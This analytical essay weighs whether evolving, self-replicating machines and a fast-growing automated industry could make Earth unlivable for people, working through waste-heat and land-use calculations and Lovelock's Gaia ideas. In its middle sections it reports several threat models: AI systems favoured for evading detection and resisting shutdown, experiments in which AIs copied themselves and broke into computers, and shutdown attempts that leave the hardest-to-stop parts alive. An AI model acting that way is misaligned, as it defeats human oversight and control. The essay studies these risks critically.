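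Selection can remove the variation it depends on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes models that copy themselves and get better at it under selection. Most mutations were lethal, so selection favors lineages that copy themselves more accurately, but a lineage that reached perfect accuracy would stop evolving.

Ellen accepts that machines can correct errors in single bits. He expects the important variation to come from other sources, such as code that systems learn from new data, factories that assemble hardware slightly differently, and old parts that machines connect in new ways. This is a good answer to the point about copying, because machines that never changed could hardly maintain themselves for centuries in a changing world.

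But much of this variation would come from systems that can predict some of its results. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models systems that generate and select their own variants, and concludes that improvement then depends partly on what the evolving system decides. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects such evolution to differ radically from biological evolution. Both treat self-directed evolution as a possible danger. People could still die if machines directed their own evolution towards a goal that left people out, but that goal would be the cause.

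Ellen warns against expecting intelligence to solve the problem. Her example is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, then reproduces in the cats that eat them. A rat is far more capable than the parasite, but that doesn't protect it. (Machines, unlike rats, might be able to inspect themselves for parasites.) *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* uses cancer as another example, since some tumours get past the immune system and kill the body.

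Cancer also gives some evidence that control can keep up with size. Elephants have far more cells than mice but don't get more cancer, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. Elephants evolved that protection because cancer kills elephants. If a runaway machine part harmed only people, selection among machines would not produce a defence against it, so someone would have to build one deliberately.

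### Who does the selecting?

A different evolutionary argument starts from how companies and armies choose AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems can meet all three, because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

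Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. A system that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will tend to do better. A system that is closely integrated into a company's daily work is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. None of this requires intent. An AI that leaves thousands of people jobless has behaved selfishly in Hendrycks's sense, even if it has no concept of a person.

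Hendrycks and Landry therefore agree that selection could harm people without any machine wanting it to. But Hendrycks's argument is mainly about how AI systems behave towards people, while Landry's depends on what hardware does to its surroundings. Hendrycks also thinks the strength of selection can vary, and that unprecedented cooperation between companies and between governments could weaken it by reducing competition. Landry thinks nothing could restrain selection once self-sufficient machines existed.

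Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many puppies they have, yet many breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The result of selection depends on who or what does the selecting. But breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs, so human control doesn't guarantee safety. Competition can also favour safety when customers and regulators demand it, as in aviation.

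In the debate about Landry's thesis, a critic said that engineers run very complicated systems with low failure rates, and a defender replied by pointing to Boeing. Boeing and its regulator had tightened their elaborate procedures after two crashes, but a door still came off a Boeing aircraft in flight. The incident shows that small oversights can combine into a dangerous failure, but not that such failures accumulate without limit. Hendrycks notes that deaths in commercial aviation in the United States fell by 95 per cent in 20 years.

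Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that natural selection could make AI systems dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. But they doubt that superintelligent systems would leave their own development to blind evolution when they could design it. Their doubt does not fully answer Landry, who expects the machines to plan but thinks their plans would miss something.

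In 2026 the argument continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI". They distinguished "breeder" settings, in which people control how AI systems reproduce, from open "ecosystem" settings, in which nobody does. Boudry answered that they had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous form of evolution.

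Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding could go wrong, because people can judge very complex systems only by how they behave, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems broke into computers to do so. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but that it makes an uncontrolled ecosystem possible.

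In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, and that people could use obedient AI systems to hunt down feral ones. He still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. The point about parasites is reassuring only while AI systems depend on people. The machines Landry describes would not need human hosts, and Ellen says that in such a world people would be the parasites, because they would be holding back the machines' growth for their own benefit.

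Much of this disagreement is about how far present systems are from an open ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators measure each AI deployment's capacity to evolve, which would give both sides measurements to check their claims against.

### Does hardware do better where people die?

None of these disputes about evolution settles whether it would push the planet toward deadly conditions. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* calls the incompatibility of machines and living things "non-controversial", citing the deadly temperatures and chemicals used in chip factories and the environmental damage caused by expanding industry. Neither observation measures how much better hardware would do on a planet that people could not survive.

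The deadly conditions in a chip factory are inside sealed equipment. A furnace may run at 1,000 °C while staff work a few metres away in a room at about 21 °C. Like Critch and Krueger, Ellen stresses how much hardware can withstand. But hardware that can withstand harsh conditions doesn't necessarily benefit from them, and most servers run best at office temperatures.

Some changes to the habitat would help machines and harm people. Metal would corrode more slowly, for instance, if the air held less oxygen and moisture. But selection favours a machine only for effects that help it more than its competitors, and all of them share the same atmosphere. A machine that used energy to dry the world's air would help its competitors as much as itself, and since only it used the energy, it would multiply more slowly than they did. Selection would instead favour machines that dried the air inside their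 own buildings.

Landry's mechanism is therefore more plausible as an account of pollution, like the oxygen that cyanobacteria released, than of hardware reshaping the planet to suit itself. Machines could multiply because they were good at getting energy and materials, and could ruin the habitat with their waste or by taking up land. The size of the machine population would then matter more than how much machine needs differed from human needs.

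Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, suggests that AI might do little harm to living things if both behave intelligently, because the two do best in vastly different environments. Species that need different habitats often have less to compete for. But machines and people could stay only partly separate as long as both needed the same land, water and sunlight.

### Could the machines leave, or stop themselves?

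Several critics point out that machines could expand elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen replies that a population doesn't make decisions as a unit. He compares the idea to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but others would stay, and those would have the Earth's resources to themselves without the effort of getting into space. He says people would be safe only if virtually all the machines restrained themselves.

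One critic answered with the example of India, where the Hindu majority has long refused to eat cows. Ellen objected that people benefit from living cows, that cows need nearly the same conditions as people, and that 4,000 years of Hinduism is a short time in evolution. The first two objections are reasonable. The third is hard for Ellen to reconcile with Landry's expectation that machines will destroy the habitat in less than 500 years, although machines might go through many more generations in that time than people do.

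Ellen's demand for near-universal restraint also leaves out enforcement. To phase out CFCs, governments only needed to catch enough of the chemical companies that didn't give them up voluntarily. Machines that valued people could similarly remove the ones that damaged the habitat, as long as they did so faster than those machines multiplied.

Another critic asked why an AI that cared about people would not simply switch itself off once it understood Landry's argument. He imagined a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill everyone he loves, and who takes his own life to save them. Another commenter added that a more capable man would first make sure that no werewolf could bite anyone again. Landry objected that the story assumes the AI's concern for people would last, which he denies. An AI might also have other goals that gave it a reason to continue.

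People could fairly easily shut down a system that was still confined to a laboratory. If it had already spread around the world, the parts that were hardest to switch off would survive a shutdown attempt and have less competition afterwards.

A few machines that stayed on Earth or survived a shutdown could not change the atmosphere by themselves. Their heat, waste and land use would endanger the human habitat only if the machines multiplied enough and neither people nor other machines cut them back.

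## How much machine industry could the Earth hold before people could not live on it?

Machines, including chips, turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, called waste heat. Even an industry that emitted no carbon dioxide or toxic pollution would warm the planet if it grew large enough. On present trends, calculations put that point far off, although several papers from 2026 argue that AI is bringing it close. A growing machine economy would probably take people's farmland or pollute their surroundings first.

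### The Earth's energy balance

The Earth sheds heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used this fact to estimate how long a technological civilisation could keep growing on its home planet. They start from an equation that sets the heat reaching an average square metre of the surface equal to the heat leaving it:

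*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴

*S* is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the sun, 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth catches sunlight on a disc but spreads it over a sphere with four times the area, so *S* is divided by four. *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The Earth therefore absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. *Q* is the waste heat that industry adds.

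On the right, *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start from absolute zero. *σ* is a constant of nature, and *τ* stands for how easily heat gets out through the atmosphere. Without waste heat, *T* is about 288 K, or 15 °C. Dividing the equation with waste heat by the same equation without it removes *τ* and *σ*, and the warming is

Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1].

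If industry warmed the surface by 10 K, for example, from 288 K to 298 K, the surface would radiate (298/288)⁴ = 1.146 times as much. Waste heat would have to supply the extra 14.6 per cent of 238 watts per square metre, or about 35 watts per square metre. For small amounts of heat, each watt per square metre adds about 0.3 K.

Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre.

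| Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Energy use | Multiple of present use | Warming | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 TW | 1 | 0.01 K | Negligible, except in large cities |
| 1 | 510 TW | 25 | 0.3 K | About a fifth of the warming since the 19th century |
| 20 | 10,400 TW | 510 | 6 K | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 35 | 17,800 TW | 870 | 10 K | Heat stress in many species |
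| 42 | 21,500 TW | 1,050 | 12 K | Large regions too hot for people |
| 172 | 88,000 TW | 4,300 | 42 K | The planet starts losing its water to space |

Balbi and Lingam take the effects in the last four rows from earlier research. The effect at 6 K is the least certain because it comes from simulations of how one extinction leads to others. Only the last of these temperatures would by itself make the whole planet unlivable. At 10 K of warming, people could still live near the poles or in cooled buildings, but they would have to feed themselves after most of today's farming regions had failed.

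The model leaves out climate feedbacks, which would increase the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by 3 K. That is nearly 0.8 K per watt per square metre, two and a half times the figure in the simple model. If the same ratio held for larger changes, 10 K of warming would take about 310 times present energy use instead of 870.

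Balbi and Lingam also compared their formula with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100, where heavy energy use might release 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gives 0.36 K of warming, which is again slightly too low compared with the 0.44 to 0.54 K in the simulations.

An error of that size matters less than it seems, because growth compounds. If energy use grows at a steady rate *r*, it reaches *M* times its present level after ln(*M*)/*r* years. World energy use grew by about 2.1 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024. At that rate it would reach 310 times its present level in about 270 years and 870 times in about 320. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 per cent a year would ruin an Earth-like planet within about 1,000 years of starting to industrialise. It could avoid this by stopping that growth, moving industry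 into space, or reflecting some sunlight away, though the last would leave less light for crops and solar panels.

### Why solar power adds less heat

Coal and nuclear power stations release energy that would otherwise have stayed underground, while solar panels collect energy that was already reaching the Earth. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), William Zhu and Lei Zhu call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. That is nearly true of wind, but solar panels are dark, so they absorb light that the ground or the clouds would have reflected back into space.

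Balbi and Lingam's formula for the extra heat is

*Q* = *P* × (*A* − *a*)/(1 − *a*),

where *P* is the power the panels collect and *a* is the share of light they reflect. Perfectly black panels have *a* = 0, so they add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they collect. This is a lower bound, since it assumes that the panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity.

A more realistic panel reflects 10 per cent of the light and turns 20 per cent into electricity. Suppose it covers ground that receives 100 watts of sunlight, reflects 30 and absorbs 70. The panel absorbs 90, including the 20 that leave as electricity and become heat wherever the electricity is used. It therefore adds 20 watts of heat for 20 watts of electricity. A nuclear power station adds about 60 watts of heat for the same electricity, because it converts only roughly a third of its heat into electricity. Solar power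 therefore adds about a third as much heat as nuclear power, and less than that on dark ground.

Even perfect panels would add a significant amount of heat at very large scales. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. That would be some 60,000 TW, or about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, panels collecting that much would add at least 35 watts of heat per square metre and warm the surface by 10 K. They would also have to cover a large part of the planet, and the loss of space for growing food would be a more immediate problem than the warming.

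### Would the surface boil in 67 years?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) give the most alarming date for the heat limit in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They calculate that if energy use grows by 15 per cent a year, waste heat will bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years. They call this the Kelvin limit. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper describes collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step if AI's energy demand keeps growing.

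Their formula is *t* = *k*/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate and

*k* = ln[(absorbed sunlight ÷ present energy use) × ((373/*T*₀)⁴ − 1)].

Sunlight supplies 3.83 million exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), and people use 633, so the first ratio is about 6,050. *T*₀ is the starting temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith give *k* as 10.0, which seems to come from using *T*₀ = 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. With the Earth's real surface temperature of 288 K, *k* is 9.3 and the surface boils after 62 years, five years sooner than with their value.

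Their choice of growth rate makes far more difference. The 633 exajoules are all the energy people use, including for driving and heating homes, whereas 15 per cent is the recent growth rate of data centres' power demand, all of which they wrongly attribute to AI. No one expects cars and boilers to use 15 per cent more energy every year. In a separate simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith let AI's demand grow by 15 per cent a year and everything else by 2 per cent, but the 67-year figure does not come from it.

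The same method gives very different dates for different starting points:

| What grows | Yearly growth | Years to 10 K of warming | Years to 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy use | 15% | 45 | 62 |
| Data centre electricity (485 TWh in 2025) | 15% | 85 | 101 |
| All energy use | 2.1%, the average since 1964 | 317 | 435 |

If the electricity came from nuclear or coal-fired stations, the stations' waste heat would bring the dates for data centres forward by about seven years. Faster growth would matter more. AI accounts for only about 90 TWh of data centre electricity a year, but if its use kept growing by half every year, as consumption by AI-focused data centres did in 2025, it would warm the planet by 10 K in about 35 years.

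*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, rightly points out that people would die long before the surface reached 100 °C. Nachtrieb and Smith's 633 exajoules already include the energy used by factories and building sites, so the post is wrong to suggest that they counted only the energy for running data centres and that adding the energy for building them would bring the limit even closer.

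These dates assume that something can supply the energy, so they are not forecasts. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 644,000 exajoules. An industry using 870 times today's energy would use all of it in 14 months. Waste heat could warm the planet by 10 K only if engineers got fusion working on a vast scale, or built reactors that get far more energy out of uranium than today's do. The sea holds enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion, to supply more than 20 million times as much energy as those fuels combined, so an industry running on fusion would reach the heat limit long before it ran out of fuel.

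### The claim of six and a half years

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), Zhu and Zhu forecast that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological thresholds much sooner, in less than 6.5 years. They propose adding AI's heat to the nine "planetary boundaries", the limits on environmental damage that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009.

By one estimate, the world can warm another 0.3 °C before it is 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Warming the air and upper ocean by that much takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates, and at that rate it would accumulate the required heat in 6.5 years.

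The division is right, but almost none of that heat comes from AI or any other machine. Balbi and Lingam put the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added at 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times the effect of all human waste heat. Data centres release about 0.0001 watts per square metre, some 25,000 times less than the warming effect of those gases. If only data centre heat were accumulating, it would take about 80,000 years to use up the 0.3 °C.

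Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor", but they also describe a scenario in which runaway demand for computing shortens the 6.5 years to four or five. To shorten it that much, AI would have to release about 200 to 430 TW of heat on average over the whole period, which is 10 to 21 times humanity's total energy use, and data centres would have to grow several thousandfold almost at once.

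*The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), a later paper by the same pair, further weakens the case for the proposed boundary. In it, they calculate that direct human waste heat is only one thirty-sixth of the Earth's yearly energy surplus, and conclude that ending all of it would hardly change the trend. AI could therefore do little for the climate by making factories and shipping waste less heat, which is a large part of what they had hoped it would do. They also want AI to help reduce the greenhouse effect itself, which could matter much more.

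The world may well pass 1.5 °C of warming within a few years, mainly because of greenhouse gases. Generating electricity for data centres emits roughly 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, out of about 38 billion from all fossil fuels. Governments agreed on the 1.5 °C target in Paris in 2015 because the damage increases beyond it. People can still live on a planet that much warmer, though some of them will die because of the warming.

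### If robots built robots

Forecasts based on data centres assume that people keep building them at something like the present pace. The machine economy could grow much faster if it no longer needed human workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for Forethought, expect this to happen in three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, telling each one what to do next. Better workers, better-run companies and more people in manual jobs together raise physical output about tenfold.
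2. Robots take over all physical work, including making robots. The number of robots can then double again and again, without waiting for anyone to grow up.
3. Machines become very small. Small things are quicker to build, which is why bacteria multiply faster than elephants.

For the second stage, they estimate a doubling time of about a year at first. Each year, American factories produce about half as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. If all that output were more factories, the stock of factories would double in about two years, and good AI management might halve that time. They reach a similar figure by asking how long a humanoid robot would have to work to pay for another one.

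They expect the pace to quicken because manufacturing costs fall as output grows. They base their upper limit on animals, and think robot numbers might eventually double within days or weeks because rats can double theirs in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. The comparison shows only that such speeds are physically possible, since robots, unlike animals, need chip factories to reproduce.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tested the one-year estimate with much better data. The United States government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. Binder replaced the workers in these tables with robots and computers, then calculated that the whole system could double in about a year if it put all its output into expanding. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive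 barely changed the result, because they were a small part of the total.

Without fossil fuels, the doubling time was closer to two years, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more equipment to build. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second, because today's economy makes few of the machines an automated one would need.

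One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar panels cannot multiply faster than they produce the energy needed to make more panels. Binder addresses this in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. He designs a thin plastic sheet with a light-absorbing film, meant to last a single year, and calculates that the whole power system could take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. With factories and delays included, the system could double in ten days to a month. Some of the parts do not exist at commercial scale yet.

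These calculations show how fast an automated economy could grow if it were devoted to growth, not how fast one will grow. In the comments on *AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1*, which sets out Binder's method, one commenter doubted that chip factories could expand fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment, but that he hadn't studied the bottleneck in detail. Another commenter asked who would buy all these goods. A third answered that automated factories on an alien planet could keep doubling whether or not the local animals wanted their products. Arms races could also drive growth even if nobody wanted more cars.

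In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give about even odds that AI will automate most work and make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. They consider land and energy possible bottlenecks, but complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits would allow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* also predicts that AI will speed up technical change, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude lower.

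### Which limit would people meet first?

Energy use would need fewer than ten doublings to grow from today's 20 TW to 17,800 TW, so an economy that doubled every two years could reach the heat limit within a few decades. Which limit people met before then would depend mainly on the energy source.

If industry ran on fossil fuels, climate change would set the limit. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 0.45 K. If industry grew 25-fold with today's mix of fuels, it would emit about 950 billion tonnes a year. Its waste heat would add 0.3 K in total, while its carbon dioxide would add about 0.4 K every year. Oil would soon run short, but there is enough coal to keep this up for decades. Binder also thinks climate damage would limit coal and gas use before supply did.

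A solar-powered industry would run out of spare land. Today's solar farms produce about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night and counting the gaps between panels. Binder's plastic sheets, laid edge to edge in sunny places, would produce about 40. Deserts and other barren land cover some 28 million square kilometres. Covering all of it with today's solar farms would supply about 280 TW, or 14 times present energy use. Covering it with Binder's sheets would supply about 1,100 TW, or 55 times present use. Doubling either supply would need as much land again. Farms and pastures take up about 48 million square kilometres, and most of the remaining ice-free land is forest or scrub.

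Electricity supply is now about 3.3 TW. If it doubled after four years and then every two years, panels would fill the deserts between 15 and 19 years after robots took over the work. With Binder's sheets, the panels would by then have warmed the planet by about 0.7 K in the simple model, or nearly 2 K with feedbacks. People could survive that warming, though it would do serious harm. Losing most of their farmland in the following two years would kill them unless someone fed them another way.

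Developers might not leave farmland until last, because they like flat, cleared land near roads and power lines, and farmland often fits that description. Floating solar panels on the sea would spare some of it.

Estimates of how many machines the Earth could hold tend to leave out the area their solar panels would cover. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough to run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. Solar panels yielding 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about half the planet's surface to supply that much power, more than all its land.

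Cooling industry with fresh water would cause shortages early in some places, but the world as a whole has more options. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. If industry evaporated all the fresh water that people now withdraw, it could get rid of some 310 TW of heat, 15 times present energy use. A large industry that relied on evaporation would compete with farms for river water. But it could cool itself with air or seawater instead, and desalinating as much water as people now withdraw would take only about 1.6 TW.

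Pollution is the hardest limit to estimate, because it depends on what the machines are made of and how carefully their waste is handled. Nachtrieb and Smith leave it out of their model, along with farming and climate change. Binder's solar sheets show how pollution could become the first limit reached. Their light-absorbing film contains lead, and a system supplying 1,000 TW would hold about 61 million tonnes of it, more than ten times what the world's mines produce in a year. The sheets last only a year, so all of them would have to be collected and recycled annually. If 1 per cent of the lead escaped, about 600,000 tonnes would enter the environment each year, more than oil companies added to petrol annually at the peak in the 1970s. Leaded petrol harmed the brains of children around the world. A cleaner design might avoid the lead, but a fast-growing industry would choose it only if someone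 insisted or if it cost no more.

| Main energy source | Limit people would probably meet first | Energy use at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | Climate change from carbon dioxide | A few times the present level, if it lasted for decades |
| Solar power on land | Loss of farmland | About 14 to 55 times, once the deserts were full |
| Fusion or advanced nuclear power | Waste heat | About 310 to 870 times, for 10 K of warming |
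| Any of these | Pollution | Unknown; possibly before the others |

Fusion would spare the most land and allow the largest industry, so it is the only case in which waste heat is likely to be the main danger. Binder doubts that fusion could multiply as fast as solar power, because the plants are big and slow to build.

An economy large enough to take the world's farmland could also grow food without it. Growing crops under lamps turns perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the electricity into food, so feeding eight billion people this way would take roughly 40 to 80 TW. That is two to four times all the energy people use now, but less than a tenth of what Binder's panels could supply from the deserts. People would starve only if whoever controlled the machines did not provide enough electricity to grow their food.

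## Do machines also need a cool and stable Earth?

Enough heat would stop machines as well as kill people. James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, thought this would keep the two at peace. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that self-sufficient electronic beings, which he called cyborgs though they would contain no flesh, would soon think about 10,000 times faster than people. He expected them to see people much as people see plants, but also to need living things to keep the Earth cool.

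### Why Lovelock expected peace

The argument starts from the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis. It holds that living things, air, oceans and rocks form a system that keeps the Earth fit for life. The sun grows brighter as it ages. Meehan Crist, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, quotes Lovelock's estimate that sunlight has strengthened by 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years, enough to have heated the Earth's surface to 50 °C.

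Lovelock believed that living things had kept the Earth cool, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. *Gaia's Fever* includes an extract from his book in which he gives chalk cliffs as evidence. The cliffs are made of plankton shells, which locked up carbon as they sank and piled up on the sea floor. Without such deposits, he wrote, the Earth would be a hot, dead planet like Venus. Plants also cool their surroundings by evaporating water, and some algae give off a gas that helps clouds form.

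Lovelock put the upper limit for both organic and electronic life at an average planetary temperature of about 50 °C, compared with about 15 °C now. In a passage reprinted in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he accepts that electronic life could in theory stand perhaps 200 °C, but not on a planet with oceans. If water vapour from warm seas set off runaway heating, the surface would be covered by supercritical steam, a state of water between liquid and gas that dissolves rock. Elsewhere in the book he gives the limit as 47 °C.

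Lovelock concluded that cyborgs would have to help keep the planet cool, and would do so by protecting living things, including people. "Gaia will keep the peace", he writes in an extract published by Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020). But he says in the same extract that the cyborgs will need the organic world "initially at least". He also suggests that their scientists may exhibit live humans, as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants, though he did not mean this as a threat.

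The later stages of Lovelock's scenario are much worse for people. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports that cyborgs might replace green plants with solar collectors, or with trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Lovelock thought that organic life would probably die out in the end, and that the cyborgs would not grieve for people. It is unclear how long he expected the first stage to last. Powell reports that the age of cyborgs could go on for a billion years, but Appleyard, who helped Lovelock finish the book, reports in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock gave it about a century.

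### The same ceiling, but different ranges

Even if Lovelock's ceiling of 47 °C is right, people need the planet to stay far below it. That ceiling is 32 K above the present average, while warming of 10 to 12 K would endanger people, according to the figures in the previous section.

| Average surface temperature | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| −23 °C | Ice over much of the sea; hardly any outdoor farming | Could run, with cheaper cooling |
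| 15 °C | Roughly present conditions | Roughly present conditions |
| 25–27 °C | Most of today's farming regions fail; large areas are too hot to live in | Could run, with more cooling |
| 47–50 °C | Lovelock's limit | Lovelock's limit |

People and machines therefore share an interest in avoiding the last row, but not the first or third. In the simple energy-balance model, waste heat would warm the planet by 10 K if industry used about 870 times as much energy as today, but bringing the planet to 47 °C would take more than 3,000 times as much. Machines that needed only to stay below Lovelock's limit could keep expanding long after most harvests had failed.

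Lovelock thought it very unlikely that the whole surface would get near 47 °C in the imaginable future. His better reason for keeping the planet much cooler than that was that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might kill so much plant and ocean life that carbon dioxide built up, and a planet that was already warm could withstand less additional warming. This would give machines a reason to keep a safety margin, as long as they depended on living things to remove the carbon dioxide.

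The brightening sun gives machines much less reason to act. Lovelock expected the Earth to stay habitable for several hundred million years, which would feel like several trillion to a being that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Powell asked whether cyborgs could survive the sun's heating, and Lovelock said they might not worry about something so distant.

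### Does cooling the planet take living things?

Rocks can regulate the climate without help from life. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes slightly acidic. The acid dissolves rock, and rivers wash the products into the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone. Volcanoes eventually return it to the air. Because these reactions speed up in warm conditions, a hotter planet removes carbon dioxide faster and cools again.

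In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) simulated an Earth on which life never appeared. After 4.5 billion years, the planet had liquid oceans, an average temperature of about 14 °C and almost as much carbon dioxide as the real Earth had before industry. They conclude that a planet may not need life to stay habitable. The temperature is weak evidence for this, because they adjusted the clouds to produce it, and the resulting 8 per cent cloud cover is, they admit, probably too low. Their result still counts against Lovelock's claim that an Earth without life would become far too hot.

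Biologists have a different objection, which *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) traces to a 1981 review by Ford Doolittle. If a plankton species used energy to cool the planet, its competitors would enjoy the same climate without using that energy, so selection would not favour it. Selection also could not favour well-regulated planets over badly regulated ones, because the Earth does not compete with other planets or reproduce.

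Lovelock and the scientist Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with black daisies, which absorb sunlight, and white daisies, which reflect it. Both grow best at the same temperature, but white ones stay cooler, so they do better when the planet is too hot. As they spread, they cool the planet, without any daisy having to plan this or sacrifice anything. Suppose white daisies reflect 75 per cent of the light, black ones reflect 25 per cent, and each kind covers half the planet. If the sun became 10 per cent brighter, white daisies would have to spread to 59 per cent of the surface to keep the planet at the same temperature.

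Boyle replies that the modellers built the regulation into their assumptions. In Daisyworld, the flower that benefits from a hot planet happens to be the one that cools it. If dark flowers did better in the heat, they would make the planet hotter. Kirchner (2003) argued that living things on the real Earth probably amplify warming overall. Antarctic ice cores show that carbon dioxide, methane and the algae's cloud-forming gas made past warm periods warmer and cold periods colder.

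Toby Tyrrell, an Earth scientist whose criticisms Boyle summarises, points to periods when ice covered nearly the whole planet and thinks luck played a large part in life's survival. He also says that plants would probably grow better if the Earth were slightly warmer and had more carbon dioxide, which would be odd if plants were regulating the climate to suit themselves.

In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, Lenton (2025) defends Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, saying it never required organisms to make sacrifices. Organisms can change the air through their waste alone, as cyanobacteria did with oxygen. He argues that unstable arrangements of living things tend not to last, while stable ones persist until something disturbs them, so a biosphere that keeps some of its earlier species tends to become more stable over time. He says this tendency has exceptions, including present-day humans. It would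 favour living things in general, but not necessarily people, who arrived after nearly 4 billion years of it.

Both sides accept that living things have greatly changed the air. Lovelock's argument also requires that machines could not do without living things. If machines cleared all the plants on land, and all the carbon in the plants and soil turned into carbon dioxide, the release of about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon would warm the planet by roughly 3 K, ignoring changes in clouds and in how much light the ground reflects. This would be terrible for people, but it would raise the temperature only a tenth of the way to Lovelock's ceiling. Rock might also remove carbon dioxide more slowly without plants, but volcanoes release so little that they would take thousands of years to double the amount in the air.

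Machines could offset warming of that size without any plants. Reflecting an extra 3.9 watts of sunlight per square metre would cancel it. Mirrors on the ground would have to cover some 17 million square kilometres of desert. A sunshade in space would have to block about 1.6 per cent of sunlight and so cover at least 2 million square kilometres. Fine particles high in the atmosphere would need far less material. Particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, Lovelock suggests that machines might put up mirrors themselves.

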